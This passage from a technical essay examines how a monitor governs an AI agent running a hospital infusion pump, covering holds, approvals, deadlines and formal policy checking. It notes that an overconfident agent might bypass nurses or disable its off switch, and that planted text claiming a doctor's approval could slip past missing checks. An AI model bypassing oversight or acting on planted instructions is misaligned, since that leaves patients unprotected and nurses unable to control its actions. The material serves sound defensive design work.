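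Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making an agent very uncertain about what a person wants makes it less useful, because it then ignores good evidence about the person's preferences. The agent generates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and exaggerated uncertainty loses more value when the agent has more actions to choose from. Uncertainty is also not always enough to make an agent leave its off switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human first signals a preference to the robot, concludes that uncertainty is necessary for this when the human is imperfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

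The game omits the burden of waiting and any source of information other than the human, both of which matter on a ward. If taking up the nurse's time lowers the payoff by 2, the gain in the example above falls from 4 to 2 and reaches zero when she errs in a sixth of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, the robot might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

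For these reasons the incentive can't replace the monitor. An agent that is too sure of itself and thinks poorly of the nurses' judgment would calculate that it should bypass them. But the incentive is useful where the policy has no limit to apply. For example, the monitor permits 19 mL/h for a patient who needs 5, but an agent that represents its own uncertainty correctly has a reason to ask about that request.

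### Refusals that don't depend on cost

An agent should not carry out some requests, however likely they are to be right. A visitor who tells the pump agent to set the rate to 12 mL/h may have read the doctor's order correctly, but has no authority to give the instruction. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction. The pump examples and the decisions in the table are not from that paper.

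| Condition | What the robot checks | Failure on the ward | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge | does it know how to do this? | the drug is not in the agent's records | defer to the pharmacist |
| capacity | is it physically able to, now and normally? | the pump is disconnected | refuse and report the fault |
| goal priority and timing | can it do this right now? | the pump is in the middle of a flush | hold until the flush ends |
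| social role and obligation | does its role oblige it to obey this person? | a visitor gives the instruction | refuse |
| normative permissibility | would doing it violate a principle? | the rate is above the hard limit | refuse |

They implemented the last two conditions as logical rules. An ordinary instruction from a supervisor creates an obligation, while some goals are reserved for an administrator. The robot adopts the goal if it has the obligation and is not permitted to abstain. It is permitted to abstain if the action might harm anyone, including itself. In standard deontic logic, checking for permission to abstain would be redundant, because an obligation to act already rules it out. Here an instruction creates only a provisional duty, which a safety rule can override.

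In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table to walk forward. Its sonar found no surface ahead, so the action failed and the robot replied that there was no support. When the person repeated the instruction, the robot had already recorded the missing support as a belief, so the safety rule applied before it tried to move, and it answered that walking forward was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you" and repeated the instruction, and the robot walked. In another demonstration, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle, and in a variant it refused an instruction from a person without the right social relationship to it. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* argues that such refusals are justified because a robot can't be expected to obey everyone it meets.

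The promise to catch the robot turned a refusal into a permit, so the edge of the table was only a soft limit. None of the rules Briggs and Scheutz print checks whether the person is close enough to catch the robot or has the authority to make an exception. An attacker who plants the sentence "the doctor has approved this rate" in a document relies on the same missing checks. The monitor therefore has to read a confirmation from the record rather than from the agent's account of it.

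Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations proofs of concept and had not yet evaluated the system with test subjects. They also hand-coded the function that looks up the reasons for a refusal. But checking separate conditions has a practical advantage over using a single expected cost, because the robot can give each failed condition as a reason. It also suggests that the policy engine can check authority and hard limits first, then compare costs only for requests that pass.

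Derner instead counts an instruction from an unauthorized person as unsafe. The robot can therefore proceed if the model rates the person as very probably authorized. A login is the better test for the pump, because a visitor can influence a language model's estimate by what he writes.

### When the probabilities are guesses

All these thresholds depend on p, which nobody knows. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. The costs are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues call estimating them a main difficulty in applying the theory, and Derner says that his own cost table reflects a preference.

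Derner tested a system that uses estimated probabilities to choose actions, with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The system asks the model ten times whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and also asks it to rate ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It then converts the answers and ratings into probabilities using 432 labeled household instructions. On other household instructions, the average penalty per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 when the model chose the action itself, even if the prompt stated the penalties. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions, but it immediately carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for a model asked directly.

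These are decisions about text, and no robot carried them out. The system is also designed to minimize the same cost measure used to evaluate it, and Derner chose it from 120 variants with a procedure he defined after seeing test results. When he applied the system unchanged in new settings, it scored significantly lower on that measure than the models' own choices in only about half of the comparisons.

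A simpler version of the system, which uses only the ten answers, could perform poorly when calibrated in one setting and used in another. With the model Gemma 4 without reasoning, all ten answers were "clear" for 199 of the household test instructions, and this verdict was right for about 81% of them and wrong for 38, according to the labels. In a factory cell and a research building, the same model gave ten "clear" answers for 42 instructions and was right every time. After calibration on household data, the system treated unanimous "clear" answers as unreliable, so it asked a needless question about all 42 instructions. Calibrating in either of the new settings and then using the system in the household also worsened the results for four of the six model configurations. Adding the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk largely fixed the problem, but a hospital can't assume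 that they would do so on its own wards.

For reversible actions, a wrong estimate is usually tolerable. Suppose a wrong permit has a loss of 5 and a hold has a loss of 2. If the engine permits a request because it estimates p at 0.70 when the true value is 0.50, the expected loss is 2.5 instead of 2. For an irreversible action with a loss of 10,000, the engine should permit only if p is above 0.9998. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in 5,000 is wrong, the hospital would need about 15,000 requests without an error. Derner's result of no failures on 142 unsafe instructions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.1% per configuration. The hospital therefore can't measure the probability well enough for irreversible actions, where it matters most.

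The main argument for fixed rules on irreversible actions is that they don't depend on how confident a model is. The rule "refuse above 40 mL/h" uses a number in the request, so a planted document can't shift it, and an engineer can check it for every possible request. If an engine uses ten sampled answers from a model, it has to store them in the decision context because they may be different next time.

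Fixed rules also contain guesses, since someone had to choose the number 40. But people can make that guess in advance, from records, and others can review it. The thresholds are most useful for this work. Suppose the hospital finds that 99.5% of its past requests up to 20 mL/h were right, 90% of those between 20 and 40, and 10% of those above 40. If a nurse stops nine in ten wrong requests, the table above gives permit, hold and refuse for the three groups, which supports the hospital's existing limits. These percentages are invented, but a hospital could count the real ones.

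The rule treats everyone in a group alike, so it also refuses the one request in ten above 40 mL/h that was right. The fixed refusal is acceptable only if the patients in those cases can get the drug another way, for example from a nurse who sets the pump by hand. Where no other way exists, refusing can itself be hazardous, as some of the railway and aircraft cases in a later section show.

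## Keeping an action on hold until it is decided

Suppose the pump agent requests 30 mL/h and the policy engine holds the request for a nurse to review. The nurse may take minutes to answer, and in that time the patient, the drug or the rules can change. The answer can also arrive late, twice or not at all. The monitor therefore has to track the state of each held request and which events can change that state.

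### The states of a held action

A state machine lists the situations a request can be in and the moves between them. This one covers requests the engine has put on hold.

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| proposed | the agent has made the request | held |
| held | an approver has yet to decide | approved, rejected, expired, withdrawn |
| approved | the approver has said yes, but the pump has not acted | executed, failed, outcome unknown, held, rejected, expired, withdrawn |
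| outcome unknown | the monitor has sent the command and doesn't know whether the pump obeyed | executed, failed |
| executed | the pump has changed the rate | none |
| failed | the pump has definitely not changed the rate | none |
| rejected, expired, withdrawn | the request has ended without an effect | none |

An approved request has not necessarily run. If the pump is in the middle of a flush when the nurse approves the request, the agent can still withdraw it, or the approval can expire. In designs that check the request again after approval, it can also go from approved back to held or rejected.

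Two events can arrive almost together, such as the nurse's approval and the agent's withdrawal. The monitor must make each change of state in one indivisible step that succeeds only if the request is still in the expected state, so that only one of the two events takes effect. Fatmi uses such a step to handle duplicate requests. In a test on one machine, 64 parallel workers submitted the same request a million times, and it never executed twice. In another, 500 copies of a request waited for a single approval and all received the same result. With this design, an agent that repeats its request during the wait doesn't put a second question on the nurse's screen.

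### Four safety clauses

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, puts what operators expect from a pause or a stop into four clauses:

1. No effect that needs approval takes place between the pause and the decision.
2. A rejected action never executes.
3. Each action executes at most once, even if the system resumes after an interruption.
4. Once the caller has seen that a run is cancelled or has timed out, no further effect of that run takes place.

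An action executes when the tool can no longer take it back by itself. For an email, this is when it is handed over for delivery, and for the pump, it is when the pump accepts the new rate. Sending a request to the monitor does not count as execution. Under the fourth clause, the monitor may confirm a withdrawal to the agent only if it has not yet sent the command. After that, it must answer that the withdrawal came too late.

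In tests of six widely used agent frameworks, Khan found pauses that did not stop every effect.

All four clauses are safety properties, so a monitor that never executes anything satisfies them. Khan deliberately leaves out any guarantee that someone will eventually decide. The clauses also don't require the facts behind an approval to still be true when the action runs, so a patient can be harmed even if the monitor works perfectly.

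### A stale approval

Suppose the following happens on the ward:

```
10:00   the agent requests 30 mL/h; the syringe contains 1 mg/mL
        the engine holds the request
10:01   the nurse reads the request and goes to check the patient
10:04   a pharmacist fits a syringe with 2 mg/mL and halves the current rate
10:06   the nurse approves 30 mL/h
```

The nurse intended to give 30 mg of the drug per hour. At 30 mL/h, the new syringe delivers 60 mg per hour, the same dose as 60 mL/h from the old one, which is far above the hard limit. Nobody has broken any of the four clauses, because the pump waited for a decision and received approval.

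Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this a stale approval, one that no longer authorizes the action because the state that justified it has changed. The same problem can arise whenever a program checks a condition and then acts on it. The gap between the two lasts milliseconds when the decision is automatic, but minutes or hours when the action is on hold. A hospital that refers more decisions to people therefore has to worry more about what changes while they decide.

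### Release, re-evaluate or reserve

The simplest design releases the action exactly as the person approved it. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system for work orders in which 20 of 85 tools require approval. When the agent calls one of these tools, the system saves the call with its parameters and risk assessment. The agent can do other work while it waits, and after approval the system resumes exactly where it stopped. The agent therefore can't change the rate between the nurse's reading the request and answering it. But the saved copy protects only the request. The system checks permissions and risk before the wait, and Pan and Hou describe no second check afterwards, so on the ward this design delivers 60 mg per hour.

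The second design evaluates the policy again when the approval arrives. The hospital's three-line policy would still permit the change at 10:06, because 30 is below 40 and the record now contains a nurse's confirmation. Re-evaluation catches a change only if the policy uses the fact that changed. If the hospital wrote its limits in milligrams per hour, the engine would calculate 60 mg and refuse because the hard limit is 40 mg. Alternatively, the hospital could make a confirmation valid only for the concentration in the syringe when the nurse received the request. The engine would then find no valid confirmation and put the request back on hold with the new concentration.

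The engine also does not have to wait for the nurse's answer before it re-evaluates the request. Under the rules of Wang and colleagues, a new observation triggers re-evaluation of the held requests it affects. The syringe change at 10:04 would do this at once, and the outdated question would disappear from the nurse's screen two minutes before she would have answered it.

The third design prevents the relevant state from changing during the wait. Suppose 2 mL is left of the ward's 10 mL budget for extra doses. The engine is holding a request for 2 mL while the nurse considers it, and a second request for 2 mL arrives, which needs no approval. If the engine has reserved the remaining 2 mL for the first request, the second can't use it. Approving the first request uses the reserved amount, and rejecting it returns that amount to the budget.

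| Design | The concentration changes during the wait | A second dose competes for the last 2 mL |
|---|---|---|
| release as approved | the patient gets 60 mg per hour | both doses go through, 12 mL in total |
| re-evaluate | a refusal or a new hold, if the policy or the confirmation refers to the concentration | the second dose goes through, and the approved one is refused |
| reserve | works only if the engine controls syringe changes | the approved dose goes through, and the second waits or is refused |

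Reservations suit things that requests use up, such as budgets, stock and places in a queue. They don't suit a concentration, because if the engine rejected the new entry in the record until the nurse answered, the pharmacist would still have changed the syringe and the record would be wrong. Peng's guarantee likewise covers only changes that pass through the governed system, not direct edits to the database or administrative scripts. A hospital will probably need reservations for dose budgets and re-evaluation for everything that people change by hand.

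### What re-evaluation and reservation cost

Peng built a prototype called MasuGate and measured both methods on simulated money transfers. Teams shared budgets, 64 clients submitted transfers, and one transfer in ten had to wait one second for approval. Competing transfers from the same budget arrived during the waits. An approval counted as invalidated if the conditions it was based on no longer held when it arrived. Progress is the share of unrelated transfers that went through during the wait.

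| Method | Approvals invalidated | Progress with 8 teams | 16 teams | 32 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| re-evaluate at approval | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 36.1% | 18.0% |
| block the budget, competitors wait | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| reserve the amount, refuse competitors | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 26.8% | 12.4% |
| lock the whole system | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Re-evaluation never let an invalid transfer through, but it discarded every approval, because the test let competitors use up the budget during every wait. Few approvals would be lost on a ward where two requests rarely draw on the same budget. Still, the result shows that re-evaluation alone does not protect a request that is waiting for a person, because any faster request can use the budget first.

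Reservations kept every approval and slowed unrelated work by about a quarter to a third in the larger tests. Peng attributes the slowdown to queueing and database coordination in the prototype, so better engineering might reduce it. In a separate test with no approvals and 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, the prototype still ran slower with reservations, managing about 64 transfers a second compared with 86 without them. Either rate is fast enough for a hospital ward, where unused capacity would matter more. If the nurse rejects the first dose after half an hour, the engine has held back 2 mL for nothing and may have refused a second dose that the patient needed. Letting the second request wait avoids that refusal but adds another delay.

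In another of Peng's tests, 256 simulated purchases competed for budgets and stock. Re-evaluation and reservation both completed an average of 70.6 purchases, all of them valid. The choice between them did affect whose purchases went through, as 13.8 approvals remained valid with reservation and only 4.4 with re-evaluation. Peng also ran Omnigent, an existing governance tool, in a setup that made its decisions before the wait and did not tie them to the later purchase. It completed 107.6 purchases, 41.4 of which rested on decisions that were no longer valid. Peng chose both the setup and the amount of competition, so these numbers illustrate the failure but can't be used to predict how often it happens elsewhere.

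### Tying an approval to one action

A confirmation stored as "confirmed: yes" could release the wrong request, or the right request twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to the following:

- the person or application that gave it,
- the approved changes, including their targets and values,
- the current state of the task and the version of the plan,
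- the policy and the connection to the tool,
- an expiry time,
- one particular execution.

In one example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, and someone then blocks the vendor. The wording of the request is the same, but the approval no longer applies because the state of the task has changed.

Each approval works once. EffectMatch marks it as used before the first step that could have an effect, and the mark survives a crash. If the monitor instead sent a 2 mL dose to the pump and crashed before marking the approval, it would find the approval still marked unused after the restart and send the dose again. With EffectMatch's order, a crash can waste an approval, and the nurse then has to answer again.

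Zhang and colleagues removed these checks one by one to see what would get through.

| Check removed | Result |
|---|---|
| who gave the approval | the system accepted an approval from the wrong source in 20 of 20 runs |
| single use | a repeated request had a second effect in 20 of 20 runs |
| the particular execution and its starting state | the system accepted an approval meant for another execution in 45 of 45 runs |
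| the link between the checked result and the saved one | the system saved a substituted result in 20 of 20 runs |

With all checks in place, EffectMatch stopped every one of these runs. The perfect scores are unsurprising, because each test contained exactly the fault that the missing check is meant to detect, but they show that no other check catches that fault.

A system can also compare the list of approved changes with what the action really did. A database can make extra changes, for example when an update to an invoice automatically creates a notification. EffectMatch runs the update inside a transaction that it can still cancel, compares the changes with the approved ones, and saves them only if they match exactly. On three database tasks, Zhang and colleagues made the database add, drop or alter a row in ways that the submitted command did not show. EffectMatch caught all 27 cases.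 A rule written in AgentSpec, which could inspect only the command, caught none of them, although it did catch all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the command.

Somebody has to write down the expected changes before the action runs. Zhang and colleagues did this by hand for the three database tasks and twelve business tasks. For a larger test with 206 tasks, they used the saved results of earlier correct runs, which a hospital would not have for a new request. A pump also can't try out a rate and cancel it before the patient receives any drug, so the monitor can only read the rate back afterwards and raise an alarm if it is wrong.

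A sensible choice is to make an approval depend on every fact that the policy reads for this request, plus whatever the nurse was shown when she decided. If it depended on the whole patient record, the next heartbeat reading would cancel it, and no nurse could approve anything in time. The rate alone would be too little, because the approval would still be valid after the syringe change. Peng's prototype automatically identifies the facts that the policy reads, because its policies can read the state only through a fixed list of declared queries.

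The monitor must also distinguish a retry from a new request with the same content. Pan and Hou calculate a key from selected parameters of the call. If a call with the same key arrives within 24 hours, their system returns the stored result and doesn't run the action again. This stops an agent from creating the same work order twice. On the ward, however, if the rate goes to 30 in the morning, down to 15 at noon and the agent requests 30 again in the afternoon, the agent may receive the morning's success message while the pump stays at 15. A retry after 25 hours could also cause an error, because it would run as a new action. Fatmi's fingerprint of the request has a similar weakness unless the content includes something that distinguishes today's request from yesterday's. Giving every intended action its own number solves the problem, provided that retries reuse that number.

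### Why approval leads to another decision

In the earlier Faramesh example, the nurse's yes only changes the recorded state, and the engine then decides again. Wang and colleagues apply the same rule to both kinds of waiting, HOLD and ESCALATE. When the condition for ending a HOLD is met, the engine checks every requirement against the current state. When an authorized person answers an ESCALATE, the answer creates or changes an authority, and the request goes through all the checks again. The old decision stays unchanged in the log.

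This has several advantages over an approval that runs the action directly. Only one path leads to the pump, so engineers have one path to check. The engine also detects whether the agent's permission was revoked during the wait. In Wang and colleagues' example, the request is refused for this reason even though the missing evidence has arrived. The policy may also have changed. If the hospital lowers the hard limit to 25 mL/h at 10:03, a nurse's approval at 10:06 should not bring back the old limit. Faramesh records the policy version with each decision, and in Fatmi's test none of 50,000 attempts to execute under an outdated version succeeded. Finally, one approval may not be enough. After the pharmacist accepts a drug that is missing from the hospital's list, the engine checks the request again and still requires a nurse's approval for 30 mL/h.

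The re-evaluation must not stop at the same rule again, or the request would stay on hold forever. The three-line policy avoids this because the hold line no longer applies once the confirmation is in the record. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a different solution in PunkGo, a program that records and limits what agents do on a personal computer. After an approval, PunkGo resubmits the original action with a marker that switches off the hold rule, and repeats the other checks. A second marker keeps it from charging the agent's budget twice. Because the markers are sent with the request, PunkGo has to ensure that agents can't attach them.

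PunkGo also shows how a hold can be in the wrong place. The agent writes files and runs commands itself, then submits the result to PunkGo for recording, so it may already have acted by the time PunkGo holds the entry. The log records the hold and the rejection, but the rejection doesn't undo the action. Khan's first clause then depends on the agent waiting voluntarily. For the pump, the hold has to sit between the agent and the pump's controls.

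The main objection to deciding again is that it can waste people's time. A nurse who has checked the patient and said yes will be annoyed if the system then refuses, and more so if it asks her again. When facts change every few minutes, a request can return to the hold several times. Making approvals depend only on relevant facts reduces this, as does a reservation where possible. If the request still comes back, the nurse needs to see what has changed since her answer. The original deadline should also stay in force rather than restart with each return.

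### Deadlines and silence

A held request needs a deadline because the facts behind it age and others must wait for anything reserved for it. If a HOLD's deadline passes under Wang and colleagues' rules, the request is refused, goes to another person or stays unresolved, and none of these outcomes allows the action to run. In PunkGo a deadline is optional, and missing it has the same effect as a rejection. If the hospital sets no deadline, a forgotten request can tie up a budget indefinitely.

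Expiry must never permit the action. Letting a routine request through after ten minutes of silence would break Khan's first clause, because silence is not a decision. An attacker could then get a request through just by submitting it when the nurses are busiest. If the hospital is comfortable with a rate that nobody has checked, it should permit that rate from the start, without asking the nurses.

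A held action has two deadlines, one for the answer and one for acting on it. Suppose the nurse has until 10:10 to answer and an approval is valid for two minutes. If she approves at 10:06 while the pump is in a flush that lasts until 10:15, her approval expires at 10:08, and the engine has to ask again or let the request expire. The first deadline should reflect how long nurses normally need to answer, and the second how quickly the patient's condition and treatment change. A very short first deadline is no safer than a longer one, because the agent will submit the request again and the nurse will face more questions.

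PunkGo reserves the cost of an action from the agent's budget while the request waits, and keeps 20% of it if the request is rejected or its deadline expires. In one test, the agent was charged 3 units when a 15-unit action was rejected. Zhang wants to deter agents from flooding people with requests, and describes the 20% as adjustable, without a formal analysis of the best value. On a ward, the charge for expired deadlines seems misplaced, because an agent with good requests would lose some of its budget whenever the nurses were too busy to respond. Charging only for rejections would avoid this.

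### Passing the question to someone else

When nobody answers in time, the hospital can escalate the held request to another approver. The ward's rule might look like this:

```
10:00 to 10:10   the patient's nurse decides
10:10 to 10:15   the nurse in charge of the ward decides
10:15            the request expires, and the system notifies the doctor
```

The chain must end with a final step that is safe even if nobody steps in. Here the old rate continues and the doctor learns that the requested change did not happen. Each person in the chain also needs the authority to approve this kind of request, since sending it to whoever happens to be logged in would defeat the purpose.

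Some requests should skip the person who would normally be asked first. If the syringe contains a drug without listed limits, the nurse's answer can't settle the matter, so waiting ten minutes for it only loses time. Wang and colleagues therefore rank a missing judgment above a missing fact. A request for an unlisted drug during a flush goes to the pharmacist without waiting for the flush to end. A definite violation ranks above both, so nobody has to consider a request that the engine will refuse anyway.

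Even a long chain can't guarantee a decision, since everyone on it may be busy with an emergency. The hospital can give a weaker but still useful guarantee that by 10:15 the request will have reached a final state or an approver will have said yes, and that the agent will know which.

### When nobody knows whether the action happened

Suppose the nurse approves, the engine permits the change and the monitor sends the command, but the pump's reply never arrives. The command may have been lost, or the pump may have carried it out and the reply was lost. The monitor's own records are the same in both cases. If it sends the command again, the action may happen twice, and if it reports a failure, the agent may plan its next step from the wrong rate.

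The danger of carrying out a command twice depends on the command. Repeating a command to set the rate to 30 does no harm if nobody has changed the rate in between, but repeating a command to give 2 mL doubles the dose. Designers should therefore prefer commands that set a final state to commands that add to the current one. Where that isn't possible, the pump can store the number of each command and skip any that it has already carried out.

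When a command's outcome is unknown, EffectMatch doesn't resend the command automatically, and it blocks every later step that depends on the result. A new attempt needs a new approval. This caution can block later steps even when the command has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues measured this by ending the program after it had saved its result but before it had recorded the success. In all 90 runs, the result was correct but the later steps remained blocked, because the restarted program found no record of success and had no procedure for working out what had happened.

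Such a procedure has to check the state of the world as well as the log. Wang and colleagues call this step reconciliation. It uses reports from the device, sensors and people, with a rule fixed in advance for what to do when these disagree. In the pump example, the monitor can query the pump for its current rate, or a nurse can read it at the bedside. A reading of 30 shows the rate at that moment but not how it was set, since a nurse may have set it by hand in the meantime. To close the request as executed, the monitor needs the pump's own record of the command.

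Until then, an uncertain dose still counts toward the patient's budget, even though this may cause the engine to wrongly refuse the next dose. Peng suggests a similar procedure for actions outside the database, in which the system sets the reserved amount aside until it knows the outcome. Peng has not yet built or tested this procedure.

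## Checking a policy before it is put to use

The hospital's policy now contains limits, exceptions, history rules and conditions on approvals, and several departments have contributed to it. A test shows what the policy decides for one request. Testing could establish that the policy never permits a rate above 20 mL/h without a nurse's confirmation only by trying every rate in every possible decision context. A solver can check all these cases at once if somebody states the question as a formula.

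### Five questions as formulas

Let c be a decision context, M₁ to Mₙ the conditions of the policy's rules, and P(c) the statement that the policy permits the request in c. With ∧ for "and", each question becomes a search for a particular c:

```
missing decision   ¬M₁(c) ∧ ¬M₂(c) ∧ ... ∧ ¬Mₙ(c)
conflict           Mᵢ(c) ∧ Mⱼ(c), where rules i and j have different outcomes
usable rule        Mᵢ(c)
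bad request        B(c) ∧ P(c), where B describes what must never go through
revision           P_new(c) ∧ ¬P_old(c)
```

A policy writer wants the query for a usable rule to find a solution, because a rule whose condition can never be met does nothing. If any of the other queries finds a solution, someone should review it before the policy is used. For example, if someone raises the hard limit to 45 mL/h, the revision query might return a confirmed request for 43 mL/h, which may be what the hospital wanted.

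Conflicts are often harmless. Where the strictest rule wins, refuse rules are meant to overlap with permit rules, so the conflict query will return many intended overlaps. Looking for a rule that never changes a decision is more useful. The kidney unit's dialysis exception never did, because a stricter rule always won even when patients met the exception's condition. The query for such a rule searches for a c where the policy's decision D differs with and without the rule. If no such c exists, the rule never changes a decision.

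### How a solver finds the gap at 40 mL/h

An SMT solver, like the one Progent uses to compare policies, first treats each comparison, such as r > 20, as simply true or false and looks for a combination of these values that would make the whole formula true. A second part of the solver then uses arithmetic to look for a number that fits the combination. If the combination requires a number both below 20 and above 40, no number fits, so the solver discards every combination that includes those two requirements and tries another. It stops when it finds a solution or when no combinations are left, which proves that there is no solution.

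Suppose someone rewrites the hospital's policy as three overlapping rules, and the strictest matching rule wins:

```
general rule   permit   any rate change
hold rule      hold     if 20 < r < 40 and no nurse has confirmed
refuse rule    refuse   if r > 40
```

The bad request is a rate above 20 that goes through without a confirmation. The policy permits a request when neither the hold rule nor the refuse rule applies, so the query is:

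```
r > 20                               the rate is above the soft limit
¬confirmed                           no nurse has confirmed
¬(20 < r < 40 ∧ ¬confirmed)          the hold rule doesn't apply
¬(r > 40)                            the refuse rule doesn't apply
```

Since no nurse has confirmed, the third line requires r to be at most 20 or at least 40. The first line excludes the lower range and the last excludes everything above 40, so the solver returns r = 40 with no confirmation. At exactly 40 mL/h, only the general rule applies, and the pump speeds up without anyone checking. Tests at 10, 30 and 60 mL/h would all have given the expected decisions. An experienced tester would also try 40, but when a gap results from several rules written by different departments, perhaps nobody will know which value to try.

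The writer repairs the policy by changing the hold rule to 20 < r ≤ 40. The third line now requires r to be at most 20 or above 40. The first line excludes r ≤ 20 and the last excludes r > 40, so the query has no solution. This proves the property for every rate, including any that tests might miss.

Changing the refuse rule to r ≥ 40 would also leave the query without a solution, but the pump would then refuse 40 mL/h even after a confirmation. Searching only for bad requests that the policy permits cannot detect this problem, because a policy that refuses everything would pass. The hospital therefore also needs to search for requests that the policy wrongly blocks, in this case using the query r ≤ 40 ∧ confirmed ∧ ¬P(c). The first repair passes this check, but the change to r ≥ 40 fails it at r = 40.

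The solver's input must also specify whether r is a whole number or can be a decimal. "Refuse from 41 upwards" means the same as "refuse above 40" if rates are whole numbers, but if the pump accepts decimals, the first rule does not cover 40.5.

### Cedar Analysis and SymCert

*Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), presents an open-source tool that translates policies in AWS's Cedar language into such formulas and passes them to a solver, so nobody has to write the formulas by hand. The tool compares two versions of a policy and reports whether the new one permits the same requests, more, fewer, or some new ones while blocking some that the old one permitted. Within one version, it finds permit rules that can never apply, that another permit rule makes redundant, or that a forbid rule always overrides.

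In AWS's example, one long rule in a photo-sharing application lets owners see all their own photos and lets other users see image files that are not private. A developer splits it into three short rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new version permits less than the old one, although the two look equivalent. The forbid rule also keeps owners from seeing their own private photos. After the developer moves the privacy condition into the permit rule for other users, the tool confirms that the old and new versions are equivalent.

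*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a framework for building such analyses and proving them correct. It covers five analyses from an AWS service. The right-hand column shows how the hospital could use each.

| Analysis | What it decides | Use for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| denies all | does the policy refuse every request? | find a mistake that blocks the agent completely |
| allows all | does it permit every request? | find a missing limit |
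| implies | does policy B permit everything that policy A permits? | with the new policy as A and the old one as B, show that a revision permits nothing new |
| equivalent | do both permit the same requests? | rewrite the rules for readability |
| disjoint | is there no request that both permit? | compare the policy with one that permits only the bad requests |

All five questions are decidable, meaning a program can always answer them in finite time. No method can do this for every program in a general-purpose language. Cedar has no loops and no operations that change stored data, so every policy becomes a formula of fixed size.

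Cedar lets a user or a resource belong to a group, which can belong to a larger group, but no group may contain itself. Stating this rule for all possible groups requires a formula that begins with "for every group", and such formulas can make a solver run out of time or return "unknown". SymCert states the rule only for the users, resources and groups that the policies can reach. This list is finite, and Torlak proves that the shortcut neither hides real violations nor causes false alarms. The analysis for AWS's older policy language, which AWS runs a billion times a day, can raise false alarms.

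A solution from the solver is easy to check, because the hospital can submit the request to the policy engine and see what it decides. SymCert turns the solver's raw output, which may describe groups that contain themselves or infinitely many users, into one realistic request with the records it needs. When the solver answers "no solution", the hospital has no request to test. AWS states that the solver constructs a proof in this case, but Torlak's theorems assume that the solver is correct. The hospital can reduce the risk of a wrong answer by giving the same formula to a second solver.

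The theorems also assume that the data is well formed, so that every user or resource a rule refers to exists in the records. Torlak notes that nearly every interesting property could fail without this assumption. So the analysis, like the validator's guarantee, doesn't cover a request that lacks a required kidney status. The formulas do cover errors that can occur with valid data. For example, if the hospital's forbid rule multiplies the rate by the concentration, two unrealistically large values can give a product larger than Cedar can store. Cedar then ignores the rule because of the error, and the solver can find a request that is allowed as a result.

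The analyses are fast on small policies. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications, each with 2 to 15 policies. For every application, the median time was below 20 milliseconds to generate a query and below 40 milliseconds to solve it. The slowest application took seven seconds for all 448 of its queries. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight applications, such as rules that had no effect because another rule already covered them. A policy for a whole hospital would be much larger, and these medians don't show how long its hardest query would take.

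### When the system changes between decisions

Each of these queries covers one decision on one set of recorded facts. They can't find the stale approval after the syringe change, because each decision in that story follows the policy and the harm comes from the order of events.

Model checking, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's method for the highway controller, covers such cases. An engineer describes the system as a state machine, and the model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible event until it finds no new states. If it reaches a bad state, it returns the path that led there:

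```
1 mg/mL, no request           the agent requests 30 mL/h
1 mg/mL, request on hold      the pharmacist fits a 2 mg/mL syringe
2 mg/mL, request on hold      the nurse approves
2 mg/mL, request approved     the pump sets the rate to 30
2 mg/mL, request executed     bad state: 60 mg per hour
```

Suppose the hospital responds by cancelling every held request when someone changes the syringe. The model checker now finds another path, in which the nurse approves first and the pharmacist changes the syringe before the pump has acted, so the hospital has to cancel approved requests as well. To write the model, the hospital must also decide what it relies on people to do. For example, the model must include the pharmacist halving the current rate at each change, or the checker will report a double dose from a pump that was already running.

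The number of states limits this method. One pump with two possible concentrations and four stages of a request has eight states. Twenty such pumps have 8²⁰ combined states, or about 10¹⁸, and a program that examines a million states a second would need more than 36,000 years to check them all. To make the problem manageable, engineers can check a single pump if the pumps share nothing, or replace exact rates with the three ranges that the policy distinguishes. They can also limit the search to runs of a fixed length, such as 20 events, which finds every violation within that length but can miss violations in longer runs.

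An SMT solver can sometimes avoid the search. It looks for any event that leads from a good state to a bad one. If there is none and the system starts in a good state, no run of any length can reach a bad state. But the solver may find an event that starts from a good state the system can never reach. The engineer then has to describe the good states more precisely and try again.

If users can create new users and pass on rights without limit, the number of states is infinite. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no program can then decide in every case whether a right can end up with someone who should not have it. The hospital avoids this problem by using a fixed list of approvers who can't appoint others.

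### From a written guideline to a formal rule

Every check so far compares one formula with another, so it can miss an error that both share. If a ward guideline requires a nurse for rates above 20 and someone types 200 in both the policy and the query, the solver will confirm that they agree. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that can use a language model to translate instructions into formal rules, and acknowledges that this step carries no formal guarantee. The translator may leave out a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or get a condition wrong. The system therefore checks that each written requirement has a corresponding rule and that the text justifies each rule, but both checks require a judgment about what the text means.

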